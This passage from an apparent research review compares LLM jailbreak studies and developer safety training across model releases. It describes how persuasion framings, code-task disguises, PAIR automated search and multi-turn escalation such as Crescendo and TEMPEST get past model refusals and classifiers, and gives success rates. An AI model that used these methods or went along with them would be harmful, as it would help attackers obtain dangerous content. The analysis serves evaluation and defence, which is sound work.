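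Neither Xu's 13 attacks nor the three jailbreak tests in aiXamine include this method, so they offer no early and late rates to compare and no evidence that developers have fixed it. There is reason to expect the method to fail, since its prompts are conspicuously long and contain many harmful exchanges that an input classifier could detect, but neither source tests this.

### Persuasion and reframing

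A persuasive prompt gives the model a reason to help, such as a claim that the user is a researcher or owns the network he wants to attack. A model cannot check such claims, and honest users make them every day, so developers cannot block persuasive prompts as freely as gibberish.

Success rates have still fallen a long way. Persuasion worked 62.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 in Xu's test, 15% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10% on o1-mini. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. Single persuasive messages worked in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fixed disguises that testers applied in advance almost never worked on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

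A low average attack success rate can hide framings that work on the first message. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five adversarial conversations with each of three frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken in two of them, both times by the opening message. One message presented the request as graduate research and the other as a test of a network's strength. The research framing also worked immediately on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five conversations per model are far too few to estimate a rate, but all three judges gave both Claude answers the maximum score for harm.

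The attack that has lasted best in Xu's table wraps a harmful request in a harmless-looking task, such as writing code. It succeeded 83% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had made less quick to refuse than its predecessor. Developers can block it, since it never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max. It was also the least consistent of the 13 attacks. When the team generated ten prompts for the same question, usually some worked and others did not, so an attacker can often succeed by trying several.

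### Automated search

PAIR, published in 2023, replaces the human jailbreaker with a second language model. The attacking model writes a prompt, receives the target's refusal, revises the prompt and tries again. Each target gets fresh wording, so a developer cannot stop PAIR by recognising prompts that already circulate online. PAIR also needs more computing. Against the open-weight Llama 3 8B, Xu's team used about 74,000 tokens (word fragments) per request with PAIR, compared with about 900 when they hid the request in code.

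PAIR succeeded 67.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 in that study. It still worked 54.5% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 14% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Fable 5.1, a related method that explores several rewrites at once beat the single persuasive messages by less than one percentage point, so its success rate was below 9%.

Deniz and colleagues tested successive models from three developers with a cipher test, PAIR, and the collection of role-play and instruction attacks. The scores below are the percentage of attacks each model withstood. They tested the proprietary models in November and December 2025.

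| Developer | Model tested | Role-play and instruction attacks | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 84.21 | 64.85 | 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | 98.82 | 96.80 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.07 | 71.55 | 41 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.52 | 99.88 | 96 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini | 68.41 | 73.67 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 96.77 | 99.72 | 23 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.10 | 97.12 | 38 |

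Every developer's newest model here did better than its oldest on every test, but the fixed attacks stopped working first. Claude 3.5 Haiku already withstood 99% of the role-play and instruction attacks, while PAIR still succeeded on 59% of requests. Grok 4.1 Fast is similar, with PAIR succeeding on 62%. GPT-5 mini was far more resistant than GPT-4o, but PAIR still succeeded on a quarter of requests.

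These are small or fast versions, not the flagship models. The paper lists them as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4 in its tables and identifies the versions only in its appendix. GPT-4o is the full model, so the OpenAI comparison is between a large older model and a small newer one. A small model may also score well against cipher attacks partly because it cannot decode them. Anthropic's pair is the fairest comparison because both models belong to its small Haiku tier.

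The PAIR scores are almost all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 requests per model and a margin of up to ten points either way. The rise from 5 to 75 is much larger than that margin, but the rise from 23 to 38 is not. Each model also received each prompt only once, and repeated attempts would probably have lowered the scores.

Some of the gains may come from greater caution. The same study measured how often each model answered harmless prompts that sound risky. GPT-4o scored 94 out of 100 and GPT-5 mini scored 88. xAI's score also fell six points from Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast. Claude Haiku's score rose from 67 to 82, while it also became harder to jailbreak. The most likely explanation is that Haiku got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on these tests.

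### Whether the old families are dead

The exact prompts that circulated in 2023 mostly no longer work on leading models. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 published methods on eight GPT and four Llama models and found that newer models within a family were less vulnerable. Its judge counts an attack as successful only if the answer carries out the original request. Some results previously counted as successes failed this standard because the model agreed to help but then provided something else, so a few of these attacks may always have been weaker than first reported.

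The ideas behind the prompts have kept working longer than the prompts themselves. Reworded DAN-era prompts worked on GPT-3.5 again within months of the patch, and the coding disguise and the harmless-looking task are both older than most of the models they still work on. Attackers can also combine known techniques, as in the universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

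A combination of attacks can succeed where each one fails alone because different layers of defence have different weaknesses. For example, an encoding might get a request past the classifier, and a research framing might then get the model to comply. Neither would be enough against a system whose classifier can read every encoding that its model can. The success of each attack alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well the combination works.

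Old jailbreaks that still work have also become more useful to attackers. Models used to give worse answers in many cases when a jailbreak made them work in a cipher or stay in character. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss in quality for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The loss was smaller in more capable models, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost little accuracy under nearly all of the jailbreaks. The loss tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

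The classifiers now in use block most of those 28 jailbreaks, but the researchers expect the broad classes of attack involved, including ciphers and adversarial prefixes, to return in future attacks. The history of GPT-3.5's patch gives this forecast some support.

### What a public test set cannot settle

Newer models may have been trained on the tests in this section. The requests in the aiXamine jailbreak tests come from AdvBench, which was published in 2023, and HarmBench has been public since early 2024. Xu's team ran two further experiments to check whether exposure to HarmBench explained the gains of newer models, and concluded that it could not fully explain them. How much of the gain it does explain remains unclear.

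The small, 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 withstood PAIR 97% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5 mini, and also did better on the other two jailbreak tests. Yet on two tests that check for toxic or otherwise unsafe content without elaborate jailbreaks, it scored 41 and 29 out of 100, compared with 88 and 86 for GPT-5 mini. Alibaba may have found an unusually good defence against jailbreaks that doesn't reduce ordinary unsafe content, or it may have trained the model on attacks like those in the jailbreak tests. Testing the model on a new, private set of attacks would help show which explanation is right.

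Resistance to one attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Across the 121 models in aiXamine, the gap between a model's best and worst category within a jailbreak test averaged 47 points. Deniz and colleagues compare safety training to overfitting, in which a system does well on examples like those it trained on and poorly on others. Developers defend some subjects much more strongly than others, so a score on a broad list of harmful requests such as AdvBench is weak evidence of how well a model resists requests about biological weapons.

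The most important gap in public tests is that they contain only published attacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, only a new attack broke the stronger system, so a benchmark of older attacks could have given that system a nearly perfect score.

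## Single prompts against whole conversations

In a study published in May 2026, Cisco, a US networking and security company, found that 2.74% of single-prompt attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 24.68% of attacks that could continue over a conversation. Most leading models in the study show a gap of this kind, so single-prompt tests tend to overstate how well a model would resist a patient attacker. However, comparisons within one line of models give little sign that the gap is growing from release to release.

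### Why conversations work

Researchers call an attack in one message single-turn and an attack spread over a conversation multi-turn, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024. The attacker opens with a question no model would refuse, such as one about the history of a war, and then asks for more detail about part of each answer. By the end, the model is explaining something it would have refused to explain at the start. Each message looks mild because the harmful context is mostly in the model's earlier answers, which the message only refers to.

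Like PAIR, a multi-turn attacker learns from refusals. The attacker can also return to the point just before a refusal and continue the conversation differently.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined what earlier turns do inside the open-weight Llama 3 8B and a hardened version of it. Other researchers had hardened the model with "circuit breakers", a training method that disrupts its internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. In those researchers' tests, the method cut the average success rate of several single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks, with up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and retry, still succeeded 54.2% of the time, although Bullwinkel's team found that the automated judge did not always agree with its own definition of success.

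The team then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand. They trained a small classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether it was processing harmful or harmless text, and the classifier was right more than 99% of the time on single exchanges it had not seen. They applied it to the final, harmful answer of each conversation, first with only the last question before it and then with more and more of the earlier turns. The answer stayed the same, but the classifier labelled less of it harmful as more turns were included. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused a sharp drop. Five conversations with a small model from 2024 are weak evidence about GPT or Claude, but they suggest one reason a defence trained on single requests might fail in a conversation.

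The back-and-forth itself may matter less than the context it produces. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole conversation into one user message, the classifier's readings barely changed and the attack generally still worked. An attacker could not easily write the model's half of the conversation himself, but a multi-turn attack gets the model to write it.

Multi-turn attackers have an advantage partly because they send more messages and so get more attempts, regardless of context. *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists a larger search budget among the reasons one multi-turn attack may beat another, alongside better prompts and better rules for when to retry or change direction. Most published attacks combine all of these, so their success rates don't show which one made the difference.

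### Cisco's tests of closed models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks (about 466 per model) in 1,456 conversations. The attacks used five main strategies: gradual escalation, role-play, misleading or ambiguous context, splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, and reframing a request after a refusal.

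Single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% for Amazon's Nova Micro, and multi-turn ASR from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. The table gives ten of the 15 models, and its single-turn figure for Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). The other five models had multi-turn ASRs between 12% and 14%.

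| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.20 | +12.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.1 |
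| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.2 |

Single-turn scores would misrank these models. Gemini 3 Pro looks far safer than Nova Lite on single prompts, but in multi-turn conversations, attacks on it succeeded two and a half times as often as attacks on Nova Lite.

Conley and Chang don't explain why Amazon's three models did better in conversations. The single-prompt and multi-turn attacks probably sought different things, which would affect the gap for every model. The single prompts succeeded most often when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. The multi-turn attacks had goals ranging from murder, where 61% succeeded across all the models, to bomb threats, where 4% did. Nova models may readily produce profanity but refuse to help with the more serious goals. If so, the negative gaps reflect the choice of requests more than any strength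 in long conversations.

Average success rates for the five strategies ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Success rates varied much more between models, with a gap of at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models for each strategy.

The single setting with the largest effect was reasoning (the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers) in Grok 4.1 Fast, which xAI offers with or without it. With reasoning on, the multi-turn ASR fell by 44.83 points and the single-turn ASR by about ten. As with system prompts, a change in this setting between two releases could be mistaken for better safety training.

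The report is weakest on judging. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they don't say which judges produced them or how much of the judging humans did. They also chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, so the figures overstate how often an ordinary attack would work. They set out to test models without added filters, but some cloud providers apply filters that customers can't switch off, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note in their introduction to Cisco's public leaderboard.

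Cisco argues in its announcement of the results that protection has to move outside the model, but it also sells such protection and says the findings will inform its product, AI Defense. Chang is more measured, saying in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't remove it. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to want outside testers to repeat the tests, though it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

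### Open-weight models

Six months earlier, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) had run a similar test on eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, which succeeded 13% of the time on average. In the multi-turn attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo both wrote the messages and judged the replies. The average ASR for these attacks was 64%, ranging from 26% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 93% for Mistral Large 2. It is unclear how many conversations these percentages are based on. The paper gives a total of 499 for all the models, but testing its 96 harmful goals with five strategies on eight models would have taken 3,840.

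Cisco concludes from its two studies that developers that publicly emphasise capability tend to have wider gaps than those that emphasise safety. Google doesn't fit this pattern, because Gemma 3 1B had the smallest gap among the open-weight models, at 10.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro had the largest among the closed ones. Chang and colleagues attributed Gemma 3 1B's small gap to Google's attention to alignment, but the model is also tiny and may be too weak to follow a long conversation and produce a useful harmful answer.

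Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, got higher rates with a stronger attack. TEMPEST, which Zhou and Arel published earlier that year, runs several conversations with a model at once. It scores each reply for harmfulness, drops unpromising conversations, and chooses among seven strategies according to how the model resists. In December 2025, Young used it on ten models from eight developers. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the abstract are the same 100 requests put to each of the ten models.

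| Model | ASR (%) | Messages sent to the model per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99 | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97 | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96 | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78 | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42 | 28.0 |

The message counts include the conversations that TEMPEST abandoned. TEMPEST reached a 100% success rate against Mistral Large 3 with barely more than one message per request, so it was in effect a well-disguised single-turn attack, and conversation contributed almost nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are a better test of persistence. TEMPEST sent them about 80 messages per request and still failed on roughly a quarter of the requests.

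DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was one of the targets. Young checked its verdicts on 500 conversations against Llama Guard 3, an independent safety classifier, and the two agreed 79% of the time. Only DeepSeek judged 74 of the answers harmful, and only Llama Guard judged another 32 harmful. If Llama Guard was right each time, the true success rate in that sample was about eight percentage points lower than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's tendency to overcount weakens the main finding, that the attacks usually succeed, although Young argues that it strengthens the findings.

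Results from Moonshot AI's two Kimi models support the result for Grok. The ASR was 97% on Kimi K2 and 42% on Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. Young attributes the whole difference to reasoning, but Moonshot released them as separate models, so their training may also differ. Reasoning also does not always help. Young cites an attack that cut refusals from 98% to below 2% by tampering with a model's visible reasoning.

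Multi-turn ASR depends heavily on the test method. Cisco measured 40% on GPT-OSS 20B and 80% on DeepSeek V3.1, while Young measured 78% and 99% on the same models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that testers state the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts with a fresh conversation, and whether success requires one harmful answer or a completed harmful task.

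### Whether the gap is widening

Zhou and Arel reported TEMPEST success rates of 97% on GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B and 100% on GPT-3.5. Young found rates of 96% or more on six newer models and concluded that developers' safety work in the intervening eight months had not fixed the weakness. But none of Young's ten models is a successor to any of the original three. GPT-OSS comes from the same company as GPT-4 but belongs to a separate open-weight line. Young also used a different attacking model and slightly more parallel conversations. The comparison shows that TEMPEST still works on many newer models, but not whether any developer's models have become more or less resistant.

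The average multi-turn attack success rate in Cisco's two studies was 64% in November 2025 and 28% in May 2026, but this drop doesn't show that models became more resistant. The first study tested open-weight models, the second tested closed ones, and no model appears in both. Conley and Chang call their study a snapshot and don't claim to measure change over time.

Their study does, however, test four models and their predecessors in the same line with the same attacks. For OpenAI, the single-turn ASR fell from 4.74% on GPT-5.2 to 2.74% on GPT-5.4, while the multi-turn ASR stayed about the same. The newer model seems better at refusing single prompts but no harder to jailbreak in a conversation. The gap between the single-turn and multi-turn ASR grew by three points, which is within the margin of error for about 466 attacks per model.

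Claude Opus 4.6 had higher single-turn and multi-turn ASRs than Opus 4.5, and the gap between the two rates grew by between three and four points. Its multi-turn ASR rose by five points, slightly more than chance would usually produce if every attack were independent, but attacks in the same conversation probably aren't. Claude Sonnet hardly changed, with a multi-turn ASR of 12.97% for version 4.5 and 13.36% for 4.6. Amazon made the clearest progress, with the single-turn ASR nearly halving and the multi-turn ASR falling by almost three quarters from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite.

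Across the four pairs, the gap widened slightly in two, barely moved in one and shrank in the other. The ratio of multi-turn to single-turn ASR can give a different impression. Conley and Chang emphasise that this ratio is nine for GPT-5.4. It was five for GPT-5.2, and it rose almost entirely because GPT-5.4 is better at refusing single prompts. For Opus, the ratio fell from about 5.1 to 4.5 even though the newer model was weaker on both tests.

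Anthropic's own tests of models released since June 2026 also show little change in multi-turn conversations. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that its multi-turn behaviour was in line with Opus 4.8's. Opus 5 gave fewer failing or borderline answers on a new set of multi-turn tests about election integrity. However, in some conversations about reducing harm from risky behaviour, its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests in both single- and multi-turn tests, so Opus 5 is somewhat less well defended when used through the API without them.

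Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed comparably overall to Sonnet 4.6. It had updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new kinds of attack, so the scores may not be comparable with those in earlier system cards. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, by outside testers, found a larger change in the Mythos class, where persuasion and automated search together succeeded more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

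## Changes in safety training and the scores developers report

OpenAI has made three large changes to its safety training since it released ChatGPT. By its own scores, the latest change, training models against automated attackers, improved jailbreak resistance far more than the previous one. OpenAI replaced its main jailbreak test in early 2026 and added another in September, so its scores from GPT-4 to GPT-6 don't form a single series.

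### Rewarding refusals

A model trained only to predict text will continue almost anything, so OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT on human feedback. People wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored highly. The chatbot learnt to refuse harmful requests because raters preferred those refusals.

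This training doesn't give the model the rule the raters followed, so the model has to infer it from the answers they preferred. It may learn a rough substitute, such as refusing requests that look like the ones in training. A jailbreak that changes how a request looks can then get past it. This fits Shen and colleagues' results with persona prompts, where GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at refusing plain requests about illegal activity but no better at resisting disguised ones.

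### Training on written rules

Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft against one principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model picks the better of two answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human rankings. Anthropic wanted rules that people could read and a model that would explain its objections instead of dodging the question. The training requests included some that red-teamers wrote to provoke bad answers, so the method addressed attacks, at least those that resembled the examples.

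Google described a similar method for the first Gemini models in 2023, using its own content policies as the principles. For Gemini 2.0, it had the model criticise its own answers during reinforcement learning (training by reward) and said this helped the model handle sensitive prompts better.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024 and used for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the safety policy. OpenAI first gives a model requests together with the relevant policy and collects its reasoning and answers. A grading model that also has the policy scores them, and OpenAI keeps the good ones. It then trains the new model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules and reason from them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model on further requests, using a grader that can see the policy to reward answers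 that follow it.

The method was meant to fix two weaknesses of earlier training. Models had to answer before they could work out what a disguised request meant, and they had to guess the rules from examples. A model that reasons first can decode a cipher, recognise that the request is forbidden and refuse. That would explain why ciphers almost never worked on o1-mini, even though it could surely read many of them.

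### Giving the safe part of an answer

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI stopped training its models to choose between full help and refusal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives two reasons. A model that makes this choice has to judge the user's intentions, which users can hide. The choice also works badly for dual-use subjects, because a question about biology or hacking may have a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one.

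Safe completion, the new method, focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user seems malicious. It rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. If a user asks how a class of pesticide affects the nervous system, the model should explain the mechanism but leave out anything that would help someone make or use a poison. An attacker who poses convincingly as a toxicologist should get the same explanation as anyone else.

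If safe completion works as intended, much of its benefit against jailbreaks comes from making successful ones less harmful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe than o3's, and that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts both in a direct comparison with o3 and in controlled experiments. A jailbreak score that marks each answer as safe or unsafe does not show a drop in severity.

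GPT-5's fast model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and non-violent wrongdoing, in tests using difficult conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI attributes this improvement to safe completion. The model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual failures to be of low severity. Safe completion helps most when part of a request is legitimate, which is rarely true of requests for threatening abuse.

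### Training against automated attackers

OpenAI used a new kind of robustness training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the approach most fully for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. An attacking model called GPT-Red continually generates attacks, and OpenAI trains Astra to withstand them while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI evidently did something similar for jailbreaks, since its jailbreak tests separate the attackers that produced training data from those that did not.

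A model that has learned the policy can still fail to apply it to prompts unlike those in its training, a problem earlier methods left open. Training against an automated attacker addresses this by finding such prompts before outsiders do. But the model may learn to resist only that attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An outside red-teamer whose account OpenAI has flagged may therefore face more refusals than an ordinary user, and their results could overstate Astra's resistance to a new attacker.

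### The jailbreak scores by release

The table lists jailbreak results that OpenAI has published since GPT-5. Ranges run from the lowest to the highest score across categories of harmful request.

| Release | Jailbreak test | Result | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking (Aug 2025) | Known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT | 99.5–99.9% safe; o3 98.5–99.5% | Not specified |
| GPT-5 main (Aug 2025) | Known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT | 93.4–97.8% safe; GPT-4o 93.7–98.1% | Not specified |
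| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | Multi-turn attackers | Given in a chart | Not specified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | Multi-turn attackers | Similar to GPT-5.5 | Full set not in use |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Fixed prompts written by attacking models | 91.5–98.3% resisted; GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8–59.0% | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Multi-turn attackers | Better than earlier models | Off |
| GPT-6 Sol (Sep 2026) | Fixed prompts written by attacking models | 79.8–90.5% resisted | Off |

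OpenAI's scores in the results column aren't directly comparable, because the test changed each time. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 99.9% against old jailbreaks. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.8% against prompts that attackers had built to beat models like it. The September score, on another test, was almost perfect again.

Anthropic also added new, more difficult safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and later updated its multi-turn tests, so its cards mainly support comparisons between neighbouring releases. A chain of such comparisons can hide a trend. If each of five releases were two points worse than the last, the developer could truthfully call each change small, but the fifth model would be ten points worse than the starting model.

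### StrongREJECT and GPT-5

OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark, uses only part of the original. OpenAI takes harmful requests from its own refusal tests, inserts a known jailbreak into each, and has its own graders decide whether the answer breaks its policies. A 99% score from OpenAI therefore can't be compared with an outside lab's StrongREJECT score.

The differences between models are easier to see as failures. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

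| Type of request | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Violence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sexual content | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

OpenAI fairly describes the main model as close to parity with GPT-4o. It describes the thinking model as generally on par with o3, which may understate the thinking model's improvement, since it gave a third as many unsafe answers as o3 on non-violent crime and an eighth as many on violence. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts with these scores, and with failures this rare, a few answers could account for the difference.

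The table shows a much larger gap between GPT-5's main and thinking models. The main model failed about seven to fifty times as often, depending on the subject. ChatGPT's router chooses between them for each conversation, so GPT-5's resistance depended on which model answered, even on OpenAI's own test. The gap fits OpenAI's claim that reasoning helps a model apply its policies. However, the two models also differ in other ways, and o3, which OpenAI trained to refuse, did nearly as well as the GPT-5 model trained on safe completion.

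StrongREJECT had once separated OpenAI's models clearly. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, it reported scores of 0.84 for the new model and 0.22 for GPT-4o, counting only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request. GPT-4o was safe at least 93.7% of the time under the GPT-5 card's scoring. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o in the meantime, but the change in scoring probably explains most of the difference. A model can resist nearly all the known jailbreaks and still fail against the most effective few, which are all an attacker needs.

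Despite the high scores, three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, two of them through conversations of three or four messages, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reports that one of the three, the security firm SPLX, scored GPT-5 below GPT-4o. OpenAI's test used single requests, so it could not have measured resistance to attacks spread over several messages.

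OpenAI kept the test for at least two more months. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* uses the test to compare the August version of GPT-5 with one from October.

### The multi-turn replacement

According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replaced the StrongREJECT test before launching GPT-5.4. The new test uses automated attackers, based on OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, that hold a conversation, respond to the model's answers and escalate. This moved OpenAI's public testing closer to what outsiders were already doing to its models.

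The new score is the worst-case defender success rate. For a budget of *n* attacks, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the score is one minus the attack success rate over *n* attempts. OpenAI plots it as a curve that falls as the budget grows.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the results vary more when more attempts are allowed, because the judge's errors add up. It calls the results "directional rather than definitive". On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as resistant as GPT-5.5 and other recent predecessors. In separate tests using conversations, Cisco had found a similar lack of progress from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

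According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company focused on improving the system around GPT-5.6, including its classifiers, and then invested further in the model itself for Astra. A test with the full safeguards switched off would miss most of the improvement to the surrounding system.

### The jump to GPT-6

For GPT-6, OpenAI added a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Attacking models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak GPT models. The published margins of error suggest that each category has about 400 prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted with production safeguards off.

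| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

Astra and GPT-6 Sol, which kept the Sol name, both did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. The size of the gain differs by 5 to 17 points depending on which of the two is treated as the successor. GPT-5.6 Sol had done better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on severe violence, worse on high-risk biology and about the same on the rest. It still withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July, when its classifiers were on.

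Like the FORTRESS prompts, these favour the newer models because attackers wrote them to beat the older ones. If two equally resistant models each failed on an independent random 10% of prompts, a test using only the prompts that broke the older model would score it 0% and the newer one 90%. Real failures overlap much more, since jailbreaks often transfer between models, so the effect here should be smaller, but it still exaggerates the gain by an unknown amount. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores were expected and do not represent how they handle real traffic.

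OpenAI guarded better against the possibility that Astra had simply learnt its training attacks. An attacker that produced no training data wrote half the prompts in each category. The scores combine the two halves, but Astra failed on only 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts, so even if every failure came from the unfamiliar half, it failed on at most about 5.4% of that half. For cyberattacks, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 17%. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate on the unfamiliar cyberattack prompts could have been as high as 40%.

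OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than OpenAI's earlier models on the multi-turn test. This test uses adaptive attackers, which do not give newer models the advantage that fixed prompts do and were quite unlike the attackers used in training. The company presents these results as a chart, so the size of the gain is harder to judge than its direction.

Greater caution explains only a little of Astra's improvement. On harmless biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of the time, Astra 2.2% and GPT-6 Sol 3.6%. GPT-5.5 Thinking had refused 8.3% of them, yet it resisted very few of the biology jailbreaks. GPT-6 Luna's case is less clear, because OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

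Jailbreak resistance and safe behaviour in ordinary use can also move in opposite directions. On OpenAI's separate safety test of cyber conversations drawn from real use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% and Astra 97.0%, although Astra was much more resistant to jailbreaks. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3% of the severe requests in OpenAI's refusal test safely but resisted only 10.3% of the severe jailbreaks.

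### Comparing a model with its own predecessor

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with the classifiers switched off, using the same prompts and graders for both, a comparison that outsiders usually can't run. The result is the clearest public evidence that a change in the model, and not only in the systems around it, made jailbreaks harder. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in much more than its robustness training.

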